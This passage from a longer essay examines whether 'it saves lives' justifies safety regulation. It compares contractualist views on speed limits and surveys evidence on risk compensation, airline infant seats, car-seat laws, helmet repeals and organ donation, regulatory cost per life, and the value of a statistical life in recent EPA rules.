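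| Driver's age | Years left | Expected loss a year (*p* × *L*) | What an hour out of the car must be worth for 70 mph to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 8.8 hours | 53% of an hour of life |
| 40 | 40 | 5.8 hours | 35% of an hour of life |
| 70 | 15 | 2.2 hours | 13% of an hour of life |

All three drivers have better prospects with the higher limit at 60 per cent, and with the lower limit at 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, then, the lives-saved argument for 50 mph fails by the standards of the people it is meant to protect, even though 500 of them will die.

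At 40 per cent they disagree. The time saved is worth 6.7 hours of life, so the higher limit would make the 20-year-old worse off by 2.1 hours a year, while the lower limit would make the 70-year-old worse off by 4.5 hours. The 70-year-old has the stronger complaint, so ex ante contractualists would raise the limit.

### Fried's charge

The legal scholar Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualists end up adding people's interests together, whether or not they admit it. If people choose rules by their prospects, and risks and benefits are spread evenly, the rule that is best for each person will be roughly the one with the greatest total benefit. If they know how things will turn out for them, almost any rule will have a victim who can veto it, a result John Broome called "moral gridlock". We couldn't build a bridge, for example, because somebody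 may die building it.

Fried is right about a country of identical drivers, where multiplying each driver's gain by 30 million can't turn it into a loss. But suppose the country has 25 million drivers aged 20 and 5 million aged 70, and an hour out of the car is worth 40 per cent of an hour of life. If the limit is raised, the young lose about 52 million hours of life a year and the old gain about 22 million. Somebody adding up the hours would keep the limit at 50, while an ex ante contractualist would raise it for the sake of the old. It isn't obvious that the contractualist has the better answer. Fried accepts that a veto for people who face unusually large risks would be a real and desirable alternative to aggregation, but she thinks it will seldom matter because we usually don't know who those people are.

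She is more critical of philosophers who give a death less weight when it is a risk than when it is certain. If we give ten million people a flu vaccine that kills one in a million, we can describe the same vaccinations as a minuscule risk to each person or as ten expected deaths. James Lenman, one of the philosophers she criticizes, allows a person to go for a drive because the risk to others is so small, but holds a government to a much stricter standard when it sets speed limits. This difference is hard to defend when the limit does nothing except permit millions of such drives.

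Frances Kamm's ambulance cases are harder to dismiss. Kamm thinks a town may let its ambulance speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But the town may not set up the ambulance so that it can't brake for a pedestrian, even if five patients would die because it braked. Once a pedestrian is in front of the ambulance, the policy is no longer in her interest. Fried replies that this makes the answer depend on when we happen to ask. If Kamm is right, saving more lives can justify a policy of speeding without justifying everything a driver might do to carry it out.

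### One death or five million small risks

Norcross (1998) argues that one death is preferable to five million small risks of death, and that those risks are preferable to five million headaches. His argument is a good test of both kinds of contractualism. Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (2013) sets out how Norcross supports the two premises. For the first, Norcross imagines a cloud of deadly gas that we can send towards one person, whom it will certainly kill, or towards five million people, exposing each to a one-in-a-million risk of death. He thinks we should send it towards the one, since the chance that all five million would survive is below 1 per cent. For the second, he observes that a person with a headache may reasonably take the same risk by driving to a pharmacy, and then imagines five million people doing so separately.

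Ex ante contractualists can accept what Norcross says about the pharmacy, because the drive is in each person's interest, but they have to reject what he says about the gas, because the one person in its path has a complaint a million times as strong as anybody else's. An ex post contractualist can agree with him about the gas, but would have trouble allowing the five million trips if the decision were hers, since about five people will die so that the others can cure a headache. So neither kind of contractualist has to accept that headaches can outweigh a death, but the ex ante contractualist ends up letting five people die, on average, to save one.

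Many non-consequentialists would object to an earlier step in the argument, because they doubt that we can rank whole outcomes as better or worse. Dougherty therefore gives a version that does not rank them. A patient has swallowed poison and has a headache. One antidote will certainly save her but leave the headache. Another will almost certainly cure both, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. Most of us think we may give her the riskier one. Dougherty argues that if we may do this for one patient, we may do it for any number of patients in turn. After ten billion patients, the chance that at least one has died is over 99.99 per cent. Yet most of us also think that we may not let one person die to cure a billion headaches.

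Dougherty doesn't say which belief to give up. He expects that Derek Parfit would stop the series, because Parfit holds that we may usually ignore a tiny chance but not when we take it a very large number of times. But the last patient faces the same odds as the first, so refusing her the riskier antidote would worsen her prospects without making the earlier patients any safer.

Parfit used repetition to defend aggregation, in an argument that *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes. It seems right to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. But suppose a community of a million and one people faces this choice once for each member. If it chooses the year every time, everybody gains a year. If it chooses the minutes every time, everybody gains a million minutes, which is nearly two years. The argument is convincing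 when everyone gets a turn, but not when someone bears the loss every time and never gains.

### When somebody learns the names

The number of lives doesn't protect the ex ante view from Norcross's gas case. Francis gives a case in which the numbers count even more heavily against the view. We can save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die, or 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from eight million. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. If that risk is too small to be relevant when someone else faces certain death, we should save Ted. A government that reasoned this way would have to reject a safety rule that prevented 800 statistical deaths if adopting it meant losing one identified life.

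Frick accepts that we should save the New Yorkers. He replies that complaints are only one part of morality, and that we also have reasons to make people's lives go better, whoever they are. Francis answers that those other reasons would have to make 800 deaths count as worse than one without letting headaches outweigh a death. With a theory that could do this, we would already know how to handle risk and wouldn't need the complaints. Frick could still use them to break ties, but that is a much smaller role than he gives them.

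John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses a more ordinary form of the conflict, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose found in public health. Suppose we can protect either 100 people who each have a 1 in 10 chance of dying or ten million people who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance. Protecting the ten million prevents 100 deaths on average instead of 10, but each of the 100 would have a far stronger complaint if left unprotected. John thinks ex ante contractualists give the intuitive answer in many such cases, though perhaps not all.

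The view also makes the right policy depend on what we know. In a case from Rüger, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, and we can see that Zeta is in the only one that won't stop a bullet. He will either shoot at her box and kill her or shoot at the other 25, in which case flying glass will disfigure the people inside and reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists say we should save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in the weak one, and each hostage's life has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualists must then let him kill the person in the weak box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what we ought to do, and it is hard to disagree with him.

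Steuwer tries to repair the view with cases from Michael Otsuka. In one, we must either cause Bob Johnson to lose his leg or release a dust cloud over 40 million Californians, which will kill exactly one of them, who has a rare genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but the person already exists and is already doomed if we release the dust. Steuwer gives that person a full complaint against death, so Bob must lose his leg. But if a truly random roulette wheel will select the victim, nobody is doomed beforehand, and Steuwer would spare Bob's leg. Otsuka would save the Californian in both cases.

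If Steuwer is right, a lives-saved argument for banning a food additive is stronger when the additive kills people with an undetected allergy than when it kills at random. A cheap test for the allergy would also make a less restrictive policy possible, such as warning the people at risk. Most road deaths seem closer to the random case. But if nothing is truly random, it is already determined who will die in future crashes, and Steuwer's view would be about as strict as the ex post view.

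### People who bear the risk and get nothing

So far everyone who ran the risk also saved time. Suppose instead that 100 of the 500 people killed by the 70 mph limit are among six million children and adults who never drive. Each non-driver's added risk is then 1 in 60,000, and each driver's falls to 1 in 75,000. A ten-year-old with 70 years ahead of her loses an expected ten hours or so of life a year and saves no time. The strongest complaint against keeping the limit at 50 is still the 70-year-old driver's, which is worth about five hours if we value time out of the car at 40 per cent. The child's complaint is stronger, so the limit must stay at 50.

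The number of children doesn't affect this result, since one child with that risk would be enough. The lives-saved argument is therefore much stronger for protecting people on foot than for protecting drivers, and it gives more support to slower traffic on streets where children walk than on motorways. Each further cut to the speed limit protects the child less and burdens the driver more, so the argument stops supporting cuts once the driver has the stronger complaint.

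A defender of fast roads could say that the child benefits too, because her parents get home earlier and goods cost less. Such benefits should count, but some people who live with a risk get nothing in return. Waisman (2025), in *Environmental Risks of Premature Death*, describes people who fish for food downstream from a meat-processing plant. Chemicals from the plant contaminate their shellfish and raise their risk of death. They may never buy anything the plant makes, so nobody can justify the pollution to them by saying it improved their prospects. On the ex ante view, a rule limiting the pollution is justified unless it would impose a greater expected loss on someone else, such as a worker whose job depends on the plant.

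Compensation might make such risks easier to accept. But *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated. If a driver's good prospects were enough to justify the risk to her, it is hard to see why being unlucky gives her a new complaint.

### When one group gives up liberty to save another

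A rule can also restrict people who have little to gain from it. *So severe and close restraint*, an essay on lockdowns, describes the response to COVID-19 in the spring of 2020 as "a massive redistribution of risk from the old to the young". If the young lose only their morning coffee and the old would otherwise face a high risk of death, contractualists will choose the lockdown no matter how many young people there are. The lives-saved argument succeeds here as an argument about preventing harm to others, since the young can't be expected to accept the lockdown for their own good.

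The essay then considers a case in which the young suffer lasting losses. Without a lockdown, each old person risks losing 5 units of well-being. With one, each young person has a similar risk of losing 0.1 units a year for 49 years, through lower earnings or recurring depression. A loss of 0.1 looks irrelevant next to death, but the total is 4.9. Contractualists must either ignore these yearly losses, and so impose nearly the same burden on more people, or count them and let many small harms outweigh a death. An ex ante contractualist should probably count them, since a person's prospects include her whole future and adding up losses within one life is uncontroversial. The contractualist would then have to add up small harms over a lifetime, as an economist would, rather than dismiss them merely because each is small.

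The essay also objects that contractualists give too little weight to liberty. Its targets, Stephen John and Emma Curran, start from a strict universal lockdown in a pandemic, because anybody might infect anybody else, and then ask which freedoms people could justify to one another. The essay replies that by this reasoning we should close kindergartens permanently to stop mild colds. This objection seems too quick, since a child who loses years of kindergarten has a stronger complaint than an adult who catches a cold. But the starting point matters when the complaints are about equally strong or the evidence is poor. John and Curran would then keep people at home until somebody showed that they could safely go out, while someone who begins with a presumption of liberty would let them go out unless the government showed that it was unsafe.

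## Does the measure save lives once its side effects are counted?

Philosophers can stipulate a figure such as 500 deaths, but a legislature has to estimate it, and must count the deaths a rule causes as well as those it prevents. The hypothetical 6 pm curfew, for example, caused more deaths than it prevented. Economists call this comparison between the risks a rule reduces and the risks it creates "risk-risk analysis," and Viscusi (2024) includes it among the standard tools for judging safety regulation.

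The bookkeeping is simple:

net lives saved = *P* − (*B* + *S* + *R*)

The net number of lives a measure saves is *P* − *B* − *S* − *R*. *P* is the number of deaths it prevents directly. *B* is the number it causes by making people less careful, *S* the number it causes by pushing them into more dangerous alternatives, and *R* the number it causes by using up money, staff or beds that were keeping other people alive, as when a hospital postpones operations during a lockdown. The equation is true by definition, so the disputes are all about the size of the three deductions. If they total 10 deaths for every 100 prevented, the measure is slightly less useful than it looked. If they total more than 100, anyone who supports the measure only because it saves lives should oppose it.

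### Riskier driving in safer cars

In the mid to late 1960s the American government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman found no effect on deaths. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his most confident result, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

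His explanation is now known as risk compensation. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, so he drives faster or pays less attention. He gains something from this, such as a shorter journey, but people outside his car only face more danger.

Suppose that 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year, and that new equipment halves an occupant's chance of dying in a given crash. If nobody drives differently, deaths fall from 100 to 60. People would have to drive very differently for deaths to return to 100, because crashes would have to become two-thirds more frequent. In that case, 67 occupants and 33 pedestrians would die. If crashes rose by a tenth, 66 people would die, so the equipment would still save 34 lives. But two more pedestrians would die than before, and pedestrians would have the same sort of complaint as the child who never drives but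 whose risk rises with the speed limit.

Peltzman used national data to estimate how the death rate had moved with income and other variables, then compared the years after the new rules with what those relationships predicted. This method is fragile because anything else that made driving more dangerous in those years will look like a response to the rules. The abstract of Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, is also more cautious than his famous sentence. It describes the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking, which wouldn't be enough to cancel the whole benefit.

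*Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) reports that many researchers nevertheless came to agree with Peltzman. Leon Robertson disagreed. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), he cited other studies in which belts and safer designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. His *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 to compare cars that had to meet the federal standards with cars that didn't. The regulated cars had far fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. Robertson estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths.

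Seat-belt laws allow a better test, because states adopted them at different times. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) compared belt use and deaths in every American state from year to year. If belts make drivers reckless, more people outside cars should die when belt use goes up. Cohen and Einav also accounted for the possibility that people may buckle up because their roads are dangerous, which would make belts look less useful than they are. They found that belts reduce deaths, though by less than the government's road-safety agency had estimated, and found no significant evidence of more deaths outside the car.

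Belt laws were associated with a fall of 4 to 6 per cent in occupant deaths in those data, which ran from 1983 to 1997. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the result, then added 22 more years of data and newer statistical methods. Its updated estimate, which FORRT records as a successful replication, is a fall of 5 to 9 per cent for primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for being unbelted and are the kind Senator Haugen wanted for Washington. These figures already include deaths from any extra crashes that belted drivers have, so risk compensation can't have cancelled the benefit to occupants. A small increase in pedestrian deaths could still have gone undetected. Belts may also prompt less risk compensation than some other safety measures, because a driver feels better brakes every time he slows down but needs the belt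 only in a crash.

### The child on the parent's lap

Federal rules in the eCFR allow American airlines to let a child under two fly on an adult's lap, and most don't charge for it. No parent can hold on to a child in a crash or severe turbulence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has recommended since 1979 that these children have their own restraints. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which would have to write the rule, agrees that a child seat is safer, and its *Flying with Children* "strongly urges" parents to use one. But the FAA refuses to require child seats because it thinks a requirement would kill more people than it saved.

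The reason is the price of the infant's ticket. In the FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011), the average group flying with an infant contains 2.2 other people, so one more ticket raises the cost of the trip by 45 per cent (1 ÷ 2.2). Some families would pay, some would stay at home and some would drive. The FAA assumed that a third would drive on trips of under 500 miles, and that fewer would on longer trips.

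| One-way distance (miles) | Families who would drive instead | Trips moved to the road in ten years | Extra miles driven | Extra road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 33% | 5.8 million | 2.0 billion | 23 |
| 500–749 | 22% | 2.6 million | 1.6 billion | 18 |
| 750–999 | 15% | 2.1 million | 1.9 billion | 21 |
| 1,000–1,499 | 5% | 0.8 million | 0.9 billion | 10 |
| All trips | 14% | 11.3 million | 6.4 billion | 72 |

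The FAA estimated the deaths by multiplying the miles by 11.3 deaths per billion. To get that rate, it started with the rate for passenger vehicles on interstate highways, 11.4 per billion, and doubled it because these families' cars would carry twice as many people as the average car. It then reduced the rate a little because passengers are safer than drivers, and by nearly half because parents with children on board tend to be sober and drive at sensible speeds. Counting pedestrians and cyclists added slightly to the total.

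The benefit is tiny by comparison. Between October 1979 and August 2011, American airline accidents killed three infants whom a child seat would have saved, the last of them in 1994. The FAA therefore expected a child-seat requirement to save about one infant every 10 to 15 years.

The weakest part of the calculation is the share of families who would drive, because the FAA assumed it. It chose one-third for the shortest trips partly because 95 per cent of all travellers already travel those distances by road. But a family that flies 400 miles when nearly everyone else drives may have a good reason for flying, and might be unusually reluctant to drive.

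The rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than about one family in 500 drove instead of flying. With 72 deaths in 11.3 million diverted trips, each trip moved to the road has about a 1 in 157,000 chance of causing a death, while child seats on planes prevent one death in about 80 million family trips. The FAA assumed that about one family in seven would drive. Even if that figure were seventy times too high, the rule would save no lives on net.

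An earlier study by doctors found a less lopsided result. *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) estimated that child seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year, and that the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than about 5 to 10 per cent of families switched to driving. This threshold is higher mainly because the study used accident data from 1982 to 2001, when flying was more dangerous. A child seat could therefore do more good, and a family that drove avoided a larger risk. The case for the requirement has weakened as flying has become safer.

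Critics had attacked the FAA's assumptions well before 2011. The agency's first full estimate, in 1995, was that requiring child seats would save five infants in ten years but cause a net increase of 82 deaths. In 1999 the Department of Transportation reworked the figures, assuming, more realistically, that families who gave up flying might cancel a long trip or choose somewhere nearer, and that small families would be the most likely to switch to driving. It still found a net increase in deaths. The FAA's *Child Restraint Systems* (2005), the notice in which the agency dropped the idea of a rule, describes the 1999 study and reports that the overwhelming majority of about 150 public comments favoured compulsory seats.

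The most determined critic was the NTSB. Its *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004) examined three actual declines in flying instead of arguing about the model. These came during the air traffic controllers' strike of 1981, the Gulf War in 1991 and the aftermath of the attacks of September 2001. Between 2000 and 2002, the number of domestic air passengers fell by 8.3 per cent and travel by car and light truck rose by 4 per cent, yet deaths of vehicle occupants under five fell from 539 to 472.

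Looking at real behaviour is useful, but this test can't detect an effect as small as the one the FAA predicted. The FAA's estimate amounts to about seven extra deaths a year, spread across all ages, in a country where tens of thousands of people die on the roads. Better car seats alone could hide that effect, and the NTSB itself attributes much of the fall to them. The test also covered only young children, leaving out the parents and older siblings in the same cars. Deaths among all car and light-truck occupants rose by slightly more than 1 per cent in those two years, but many other things affect that total, so the rise doesn't prove the FAA right.

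The NTSB also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the totals. Passengers must stow a bag for take-off but may hold a child of the same weight, and nobody would exempt passengers over 80 from wearing a belt. Perhaps every passenger is owed basic protection, but it is hard to see why an infant on a plane is owed a safe seat when requiring one increases the danger to infants in cars.

In a book on airline safety, Ralph Nader and Wesley Smith accused the FAA of protecting "theoretical children driving in cars" at the expense of "real flesh-and-blood infants". Bishai (2003), in *Hearts and Minds and Child Restraints in Airplanes*, replies that the infants in cars really do crash and die, but we can't tell from the scene of an accident that the parents would have flown if it had cost $100 less. Nader and Smith were treating the infants on planes as identified victims, but before a crash nobody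 knows who any of these children will be. The difference is that we can name the airline victims afterwards, which seems a poor reason to let more children die.

Newman and colleagues and Bishai both favour letting parents use an empty adjacent seat for free, an option the FAA had itself modelled. This protects some infants and gives nobody a reason to drive. It would protect fewer of them now than it once would have, because planes are fuller. The NTSB gave average seat occupancy as 73 per cent in 2003, and the FAA gave it as 83 per cent in its 2011 paper. The FAA's position still has admirers, including Kaufman (2026), who calls it a favourite example of thoughtful rulemaking in *Allow Carriers on Planes*.

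### Car seats and third children

Child seats are much more useful in cars, where crashes are common, and American states have required them since the late 1970s. The first laws usually covered children up to about three. According to research quoted in *On Car Seats as Contraception*, the median age at which a child may use an ordinary belt is now eight. Many cars can't fit three child seats in the back, so a couple with two young children may need a bigger car before they have a third.

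Nickerson and Solomon (2024), in *Car Seats as Contraception*, tested whether this affects births by comparing families in states with different age limits. A woman whose two children were both young enough to need car seats was 0.73 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year. The effect appeared only for third children, in households with access to a car and with a man present, who would probably take the other front seat. We would expect this pattern if the cause is limited space in the car. They estimate that in 2017 the laws prevented 57 child deaths and 8,000 births, and that the laws have prevented 145,000 births since 1980.

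*Do Car Seat Mandates Reduce the Number of Children Families Have?* (2020) notes that the study is correlational and needs many controls, and that some narrow seats fit three across even in a small car. A parent commenting on *On Car Seats as Contraception* recalled that the cost of daycare had mattered far more than car seats and that they hadn't known about their state's law. This suggests that the effect on any one decision is small, though one family's experience doesn't refute a statistical estimate, and people can notice that a third seat won't fit without knowing the law.

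Even if the figures are right, the 8,000 prevented births shouldn't be counted in net lives saved, because nobody died. In a discussion at Econlib (2021), a reader called Dylan pointed out that if unconceived children counted, we would have to object to contraception and even abstinence. The economist Scott Sumner questioned whether it was nonsensical to count them, and some philosophers do think that creating a happy life is a benefit. Whichever view is right, thousands of couples who wanted another child didn't have one. That is a serious loss to them, and supporters of the laws had presumably thought of the burden as mere inconvenience in the car. The births therefore affect premises 2 and 3, but not premise 1.

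### Organs from riders without helmets

Relaxing a rule can also save lives. Healthy young people who die of head injuries are good organ donors, and motorcyclists without helmets are more likely to die that way. Dickert-Conlin, Elder and Moore (2011), in *Donorcycles*, studied seven states that changed their universal helmet laws between 1994 and 2007. Six repealed a law and one introduced one. After a repeal, organ donations from people killed in motor accidents rose by about 10 per cent. Nearly all the increase came from men, who make up over 90 per cent of motorcyclists killed, and donations from people who died in other ways didn't change. Both facts suggest that the repeals caused the increase.

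Each death of a rider without a helmet prevented or delayed up to 0.33 deaths on the transplant waiting list. A helmet law that prevents 100 rider deaths may therefore lead to as many as 33 deaths on the waiting list, for a net saving of at least 67 lives. The true offset may be smaller, because the 0.33 figure includes deaths that were only delayed. The benefit of extra organs is also hard to measure from waiting lists. Dickert-Conlin, Elder and Teltser's *Allocating Scarce Organs* finds that each organ from a deceased donor in a region leads five more patients to join the list there, so a list can get longer while more people on it receive transplants. Jaehnert's 2019 student thesis, *The Impact of Universal Motorcycle Helmet Regulation on Deceased Organ Donors*, disputes the original study's method altogether.

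### Money that might have saved somebody else

A rule can lead to more deaths more indirectly if it uses money that would have saved more people elsewhere. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tengs and colleagues collected cost-effectiveness estimates for 587 American measures. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median was $19,000 per year of life for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. According to a summary Tengs wrote for the NCPA, a think tank, rules on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $2.8 million a year and save at most one life a decade.

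In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and John Graham calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones could save about 60,000 more lives a year. Graham called the failure to do this "statistical murder". The Center for American Progress describes the claim as saying that irrational government regulation kills 60,000 people each year.

The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling argues in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002) that nothing in the two studies supports that description. Many of the toxin controls on the list may never have come into force, and dropping a rule that nobody adopted frees no money for anything else. She concedes that this point was little more than speculation as long as Tengs and Graham declined to answer questions about their data. But the broader objection is sound. The 60,000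 figure estimates how many people better spending could save, not how many regulation kills, and many of them would be saved by expanding cheap measures.

In an earlier paper, *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions*, Heinzerling criticised a table by John Morrall, a government economist, in which the cost of saving a life ranged from $100,000 to $72 billion. Heinzerling shows that much of this range came from Morrall's own adjustments to agencies' estimates of risk and from discounting, which gives less weight to a death the further off it is. At 10 per cent a year, a cancer death prevented in thirty years counts as about a seventeenth of one prevented today. Without those changes, all but two of the rules cost less than $5 million per life saved. An agency can exaggerate a risk, so some adjustment may be right, but the largest figures depend on a moral judgement about how much future deaths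 count, and readers of the table wouldn't see that judgement.

Whether forgone lives count against a rule also depends on how the money would otherwise have been spent. If a health service with a fixed budget buys an expensive drug, it has to drop some other treatment, and patients may die as a result. But a factory required to spend $50 million on filters wouldn't otherwise have spent the money on vaccines. If vaccines would save more lives for the same money, that is still a good reason to adopt them, but the filters didn't cause the deaths that vaccines would have prevented.

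### When the cost itself shortens lives

The filters could still cause deaths by making people poorer, since people with less income spend less on their health. Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, gives a formula for the amount of spending that leads to one death:

*C* = *V* ÷ *m*

*V* is the value of a statistical life, the total a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. *m* is the share of each extra dollar of income that people spend on health. If people cut their health spending by *V* dollars, we should expect about one more death. But they cut health spending by only *m* dollars for each dollar of income they lose, so it takes a loss of *V* ÷ *m* dollars to cause that death. If *V* is $10 million and *m* is 10 per cent, a rule that costs more than $100 million for each life it saves will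 cause more deaths than it prevents.

Viscusi's own estimate was one death for every $30 million to $70 million in regulatory costs. *The Cost-Per-Life-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations* (Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi, 1999) accounted for income's effect on risky behaviour and arrived at $15 million. The latest estimate, from *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021), is $83 million to $134 million. Opponents of regulation sometimes use much lower numbers. The Hoover Institution describes one death for every $7 million to $10 million as a "conservative" estimate, although a lower figure implies that regulation causes more deaths.

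The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a rule costs $10 million for each life it saves directly.

| Source of the estimate | Spending that costs one life | Deaths caused per 100 prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Hoover Institution | $7–10 million | 100–143 |
| Lutter and colleagues | $15 million | 67 |
| Viscusi | $30–70 million | 14–33 |
| Broughel and Viscusi | $83–134 million | 7–12 |

Converting the older figures to today's dollars would raise them somewhat, but a gap would remain. Part of the difficulty is that sick people earn less, so a simple comparison of incomes and death rates will exaggerate how many deaths poverty causes. *Death by Regulation*, an earlier paper by Broughel and Viscusi, gives this as a reason to prefer the formula. But the formula infers deaths from what people spend rather than counting actual deaths.

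It can also mislead when a cost to one person is income to another. Newman and colleagues calculated that if a child's ticket cost $200, compulsory aircraft seats would cost about $1.3 billion for each life saved, even if no family drove instead of flying. At Broughel and Viscusi's midpoint of $108.5 million per death, that spending would cause about twelve deaths. But if the seat would have flown empty, most of the $200 simply moves from the family to the airline, and the people who receive it can spend it on health care. Twelve deaths is therefore an overestimate, unless the families are much poorer than those people.

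### Which rules are likely to backfire

None of these side effects is a general reason to doubt that safety rules save lives. The best studies of seat-belt laws found risk compensation too small to detect. Lost organ donations offset at most a third of the lives a helmet law saves. Lost income probably offsets about a tenth of the lives saved by a rule costing $10 million per life, though this figure is the least certain because it comes mostly from theory. Only substitution has a convincing example of a rule that would cause more deaths than it prevents. Even there, nobody has measured how many families would drive instead, and the conclusion is secure only because so few would need to switch for total deaths to rise.

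The reversal was possible because the direct benefit was so small. If requiring child seats on planes saved a thousand infants a decade, the rule would still save lives overall despite 72 road deaths, and those deaths would be a reason to make tickets cheaper. When a rule will save only one person, almost any side effect can outweigh that benefit. So side effects most need checking when people defend a measure by saying "if it saves just one life."

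## How do governments put a price on a reduced risk of death?

Even an accurate count of net lives saved can't tell a government whether a rule is worth its cost. The enough-lives version of the argument also needs a rate of exchange, and many governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $120 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average one fewer of them will die, and together they would pay $12 million, so the VSL is $12 million. For one person,

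VSL = *w* ÷ *r*

where *w* is the most she would pay and *r* is the reduction in her risk ($120 ÷ 0.00001 = $12 million).

The rate in this example holds only for small risks, so it doesn't show what anyone thinks her own life is worth. A person who would pay $120 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death wouldn't agree to be killed for $12 million, and few people could raise $12 million to escape certain death. A U.S. Coast Guard memo to the service's economists states that a VSL of $13.2 million does not mean that a specific human life is worth that much. Rescuers therefore can't use the VSL to decide how much to spend on a trapped miner. The VSL is also an ex ante figure, which ex post contractualists will reject because it leaves out the complaints of the people who go on to die.

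### Wages, surveys and official values

Economists estimate the VSL mainly from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year and pays $1,200 more. For every 10,000 workers who take the riskier job, one extra death is expected and the extra pay totals $12 million, which is the estimated VSL. This method assumes that workers know the risk and could have taken the safer job. Dangerous jobs also tend to differ from safe ones in other ways, such as noise or night shifts, and the people who take them may mind danger less than most people do.

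The alternative is to survey people about what they would pay for a safer road or cleaner air. Surveys can include retired people, who have no wages to study. But respondents don't have to pay the amounts they give, and their answers change with the order of the questions and with which other items the survey includes.

Official figures vary widely. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and real incomes, now sets the figure for American transport analysts at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The British government's figure for 2013 was £1.7 million, then about $2.7 million, compared with the American department's $9.2 million. At those values, a crash barrier that cost $5 million for each life it saved would have passed a cost-benefit test in the United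 States but failed one in Britain. Americans were not three times richer than Britons, so much of the gap probably comes from method, since the British figure came from surveys and the American one from wages.

### A rule with the deaths left out

To judge a rule, an agency multiplies the number of deaths it expects to prevent by the VSL, adds any other benefits and subtracts the cost. If preventing deaths is the only benefit, the rule passes when it costs less than the VSL for each life saved. Requiring child seats on planes would fail this test because it would cost $1.3 billion per life saved, about ninety times the VSL, even if no family drove instead.

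In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed tighter limits on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines. These gases help form ozone and fine particles, which can kill people with heart or lung disease. Utility Dive reports that the agency expected the rule to cost $166 million and to produce net benefits of up to $340 million, partly through better health. If each prevented death is valued at $12 million, preventing 14 deaths would have covered the cost.

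The final rule, issued in January 2026, changed both the limits and the estimated costs and savings. The EPA (2026) tightened the limits for some turbines, at a cost of about $19 million. It loosened them for large, efficient turbines that run less than half the time, which will save their operators $53 million to $106 million, mainly in fuel. It concluded that the rule would save $34 million to $87 million overall. The EPA acknowledged that the looser limit allows more nitrogen oxides and that this is a harm, but it put no money value on that harm or on the pollution that the tighter limits will prevent.

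The agency said its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It would keep estimating emissions, but would stop putting a money value on the benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone until it was confident enough in its models. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports that, according to an internal email, the new wording would go into all proposals from the EPA's air office. An EPA spokesperson told Carrier Management (2026) that declining to monetise a health effect is not the same as declining to consider it.

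Some of the uncertainty is real. The EPA had often used a national average for the benefit of removing a ton of pollution, although a ton released upwind of a city does more harm than a ton released in a desert. The health effects of particles are also harder to measure where the air is already fairly clean. But these are reasons to give a wide range rather than leave the deaths out, since omitting them from the total has the same effect as valuing them at zero.

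The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026) shows this. It covers the repeal of tighter limits on mercury and other toxic metals from power stations. The EPA expects the repeal to add up to about 1,500 pounds of mercury a year, but it equates the net benefits with the $670 million that power companies will save. The EPA had adopted the tighter limits even though their estimated costs exceeded their estimated benefits. According to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*, the agency estimated in 2024 that they would cost $860 million and bring $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits. Agencies may adopt such rules, and according to the Coast Guard memo, priced benefits and costs shouldn't be the sole test of whether a regulation is justified.

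Putting the 2024 benefits back into the 2026 calculation wouldn't reverse the result, since $430 million is still less than $670 million after adjusting for inflation. But the true harm could be larger, because the EPA now expects power stations to burn more coal than it forecast in 2024.

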